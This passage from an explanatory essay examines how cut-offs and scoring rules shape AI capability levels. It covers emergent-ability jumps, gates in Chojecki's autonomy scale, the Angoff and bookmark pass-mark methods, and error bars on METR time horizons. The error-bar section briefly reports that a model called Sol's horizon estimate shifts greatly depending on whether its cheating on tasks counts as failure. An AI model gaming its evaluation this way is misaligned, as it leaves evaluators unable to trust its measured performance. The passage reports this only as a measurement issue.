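A scoring rule can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model has to get every one right. If mistakes are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy on each step raised to the 20th power.

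| Accuracy on each step | Expected wrong steps out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Between 0.80 and 0.95, each row raises accuracy by the same amount and lowers the expected number of wrong steps by one. But success on the whole task barely changes at first and then triples. If a level began at 30% success, a model would seem to make no progress up to 0.90 and then suddenly reach the level. The jump in the share of research that Claude leads can have a different cause, which is many tasks of similar difficulty crossing the same line, but both jumps are effects of the measurement.

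Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about "emergent abilities" in their 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had used the term for abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could predict from the small ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps in ability came from the choice of metric. The steps in their analysis were tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.

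They tested the idea on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy, which required every digit to be right, jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the models improved smoothly with size.

They also found that larger test sets made some jumps disappear, even when every digit had to be right. A model with a 1% chance of getting each question right will usually score zero on a test of 20 questions. With enough questions, all the GPT-3 models scored above chance.

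On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. Under one, an answer earned credit only if it exactly matched the correct text, and under the other, only if it was the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted the images whose error was below a cut-off they chose, and for some cut-offs this count jumped.

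They didn't claim that every jump is an illusion, and later research gives good reason not to. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of exam questions using the probability a model gave to the right answer. This measure is continuous, but performance still began to improve only after the model's prediction error in training fell below a certain level.

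*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes another test. Researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. The results fell into two clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time, including word length and vocabulary.

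These findings come from particular tests and, in two of the cases, from simple or small models, so they don't show how often a jump in a frontier model is real. They do show that a continuous metric doesn't always remove a jump, contrary to the simplest reading of Schaeffer and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, raises the question of whether an ability that jumps under one metric but rises smoothly under another should still count as emergent.

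Whether the ability is emergent hardly matters to someone with a 20-step job, because a rise in the success rate from 1% to 36% is a large practical change even if accuracy on each step rose smoothly.

### Exact numbers without a reason

Precise cut-offs make a scale easier to apply but no less arbitrary. Przemyslaw Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* has some of the most exact level definitions published. Chojecki scores an agent from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes and sets a minimum score, which he calls a gate, for most of them. This table shows five.

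| Axis | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Self-revision | Above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

As with the 60% gate for using tools, Chojecki gives no argument for choosing, say, 0.70 in planning over 0.65. It isn't even clear how good an agent with a score of 0.70 is, because the score depends on two reference points:

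score = (raw result − lower reference) ÷ (upper reference − lower reference)

He suggests an expert team's performance as the upper reference in one place and a typical well-educated adult's in another. Suppose an agent's raw result is 60%, the lower reference is 30%, the adult gets 70% and the expert team gets 90%. The agent then scores 0.75 against the adult and 0.50 against the team. Only the first score passes the AAI-3 gate for planning.

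Chojecki suggests that before an agent can reach AAI-2 or AAI-3, checkers should confirm at least 85% of the items it retrieves, and its hallucination rate should be no more than 5%. He defines the hallucination rate as the share they don't confirm. The 85% cut-off has no effect, because an agent that meets the 5% limit has at least 95% of its items confirmed. Changing the 85% to 60% or 94% would not alter any rating.

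Other gates leave gaps between levels. AAI-0 and AAI-1 both require a self-revision score of exactly 0, while AAI-2 requires an agent to keep improving itself for at least seven consecutive days. Under a literal reading, an agent that improved itself for six days and then stopped would have no level. Chojecki probably meant the zeros to describe typical agents, but they also affect his overall index. The index is a geometric mean, so it is 0 whenever any axis with positive weight scores 0. Every agent at AAI-0 or AAI-1 therefore has an index of 0, so the index can't distinguish a fixed script from an agent that plans and uses tools.

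Exact gates have the advantage of making problems like these easier to find than they would be in a vague scale. Chojecki didn't test any actual agents, and testing a few would probably have exposed most of these problems.

### How examiners justify a pass mark

Examiners have methods for giving reasons for a cut-off. The best known is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. Judges imagine a barely competent candidate, as in the 1954 method, but each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of these estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the organisers usually average the judges' marks.

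On a test of 50 questions, a judge whose estimates average 0.62 sets a pass mark of 31, and one whose estimates average 0.50 sets it at 25. The combined pass mark is 28, so a candidate who scores 27 fails although one of the judges would have passed them. Judges often disagree by this much, because it is hard to imagine a borderline candidate and harder to put a probability on what they would do. Organisers commonly let the judges discuss their estimates and see how real candidates did. This brings the estimates closer together, but partly because some judges defer to others.

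The bookmark method requires fewer judgements. Organisers use real candidates' results to arrange the questions from easiest to hardest. Each judge works through them and places a bookmark where a borderline candidate would no longer have a good chance of answering correctly, usually defined as two in three. The pass mark is the level of ability at which someone has that chance of answering the marked question correctly.

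The two-in-three rule is itself a cut-off. Suppose a judge places the bookmark at a question with demand level 3 on an ADeLe scale, and the success curve has a steepness of 1. The pass mark is then an ability of 3.7. If the organisers had defined a good chance as 50%, the same bookmark would give a pass mark of 3.0, and at 80% it would give 4.4. Judges could compensate by moving the bookmark, but they would have to move it by the right amount.

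The Angoff and bookmark methods often give different pass marks for the same test, and so can two panels using the same method. But the spread between judges at least shows how uncertain a cut-off is. If ten judges put the pass mark anywhere from 25 to 31, a difference between 27 and 28 shouldn't matter much.

AI scales could borrow the Angoff method fairly directly. The OECD asks for abilities that a system shows consistently, but doesn't give a success rate. It could ask people who run restaurant kitchens how often they would accept a breakage from a robot that unloads the dishwasher. Some might say one load in 50 and others one in 500, but they would base their answers on the cost of plates and staff time.

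The bookmark method is a worse fit for AI models because it assumes that a candidate who can answer the hard questions can also answer the easy ones. AI models violate this assumption often enough to distort METR's curves.

### Error bars, several cut-offs and rules set in advance

A level can have error bars like any other measurement. Suppose a scale put cut-offs at 8 hours (a working day) and 40 hours (a working week) on METR's 50% horizon. Under the standard rule, Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours falls in the middle level, but its interval starts at 5 hours, in the level below, and reaches the edge of the level above. "Middle level, possibly lower" would be a fair report, and readers who saw it would not put much weight on a comparison with a model at 7 hours.

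Error bars usually cover only some of the uncertainty. The interval of 5 to 40 hours applies only if cheating counts as failure, and the estimate under the opposite rule lies far outside it. METR found that estimates generally stayed within its very wide intervals after reasonable changes to the fitted curve, so the treatment of cheating mattered much more for Sol than those changes did for earlier models.

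Chojecki tries to account for uncertainty by requiring a superintelligent agent to beat expert teams in every family of tasks by about two standard errors, a conventional threshold for statistical evidence. Meeting it shows that an advantage is probably real, but not that it is large. Suppose an agent scores 0.01 higher than the experts on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. This advantage is half a standard error with 25 tasks, which is too small to pass, but two standard errors with 400 tasks, so assessors could get the agent classed as superintelligent by adding tasks to the test.

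Publishing results under several cut-offs lets readers see whether the order depends on the cut-off, which they couldn't learn from a single result. In the example with three abilities, a report could state that A has the higher average level for upper cut-offs above 70 and up to 87, and B for all others. METR did something similar by publishing all three of Sol's horizons. When the order is the same under every plausible cut-off, readers don't need to decide which one is right.

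Fixing the rules in advance prevents people from choosing a rule because they like its result. The rules should cover the cut-offs, the tasks, the success rate, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating. Chojecki proposes that assessors publish several of his thresholds before an audit and keep the reference points unchanged while a leaderboard is running.

The danger is greatest when there are many results to choose from. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics for each and about 10 families of models, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations. If one in 10,000 showed a jump by chance, a researcher who searched them all would find about nine.

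But a rule fixed in advance can still be bad. If Chojecki's assessors published a planning gate of 0.70 a year before the test, nobody could accuse them of choosing it to favour a particular agent, but they would still have no reason for choosing that number. They might also have to keep using the rule after a new kind of model had made it useless. A sensible compromise is to change the rule openly and re-rate the old systems under the new one.

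### Whether vague boundaries make levels worthless

A sceptic could go further and argue that if nobody can explain why Expert starts at the 90th percentile and not the 89th, then perhaps neither "Expert" nor any other level means anything.

The argument is a version of an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet three grains are not a heap. Most people conclude that heaps exist but that some piles are unclear cases. Similarly, suppose reasonable people would start the Expert level anywhere from the 80th to the 95th percentile. A system at the 98th percentile would be Expert under any of these cut-offs and one at the 40th under none, so the choice affects only systems between the 80th and 95th.

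How much this helps depends on where the systems fall. If 100 systems were spread evenly across the percentiles, about 15 would be in the disputed range, and the level would be informative about the other 85. If they were all recent models from leading companies, they might all fall between the 82nd and 94th percentiles, and the sceptic would be right about that comparison. The level would still distinguish those models from a much weaker one, but it wouldn't help anyone choose among them.

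A better form of the objection is that a vague definition lets a company resolve unclear cases to suit itself. A company with a system at the 88th percentile can tell investors that it is Expert and tell regulators that it isn't. That is a good reason to set the cut-off before the test and let someone else apply it. The objection doesn't apply equally to all levels, since whether an agent can send a payment without a person's approval is seldom a matter of degree.

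The sceptic's advice would also be hard to follow when someone has to act. A company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release has to choose yes or no, so it needs a cut-off, even one that could reasonably have been a little higher or lower.
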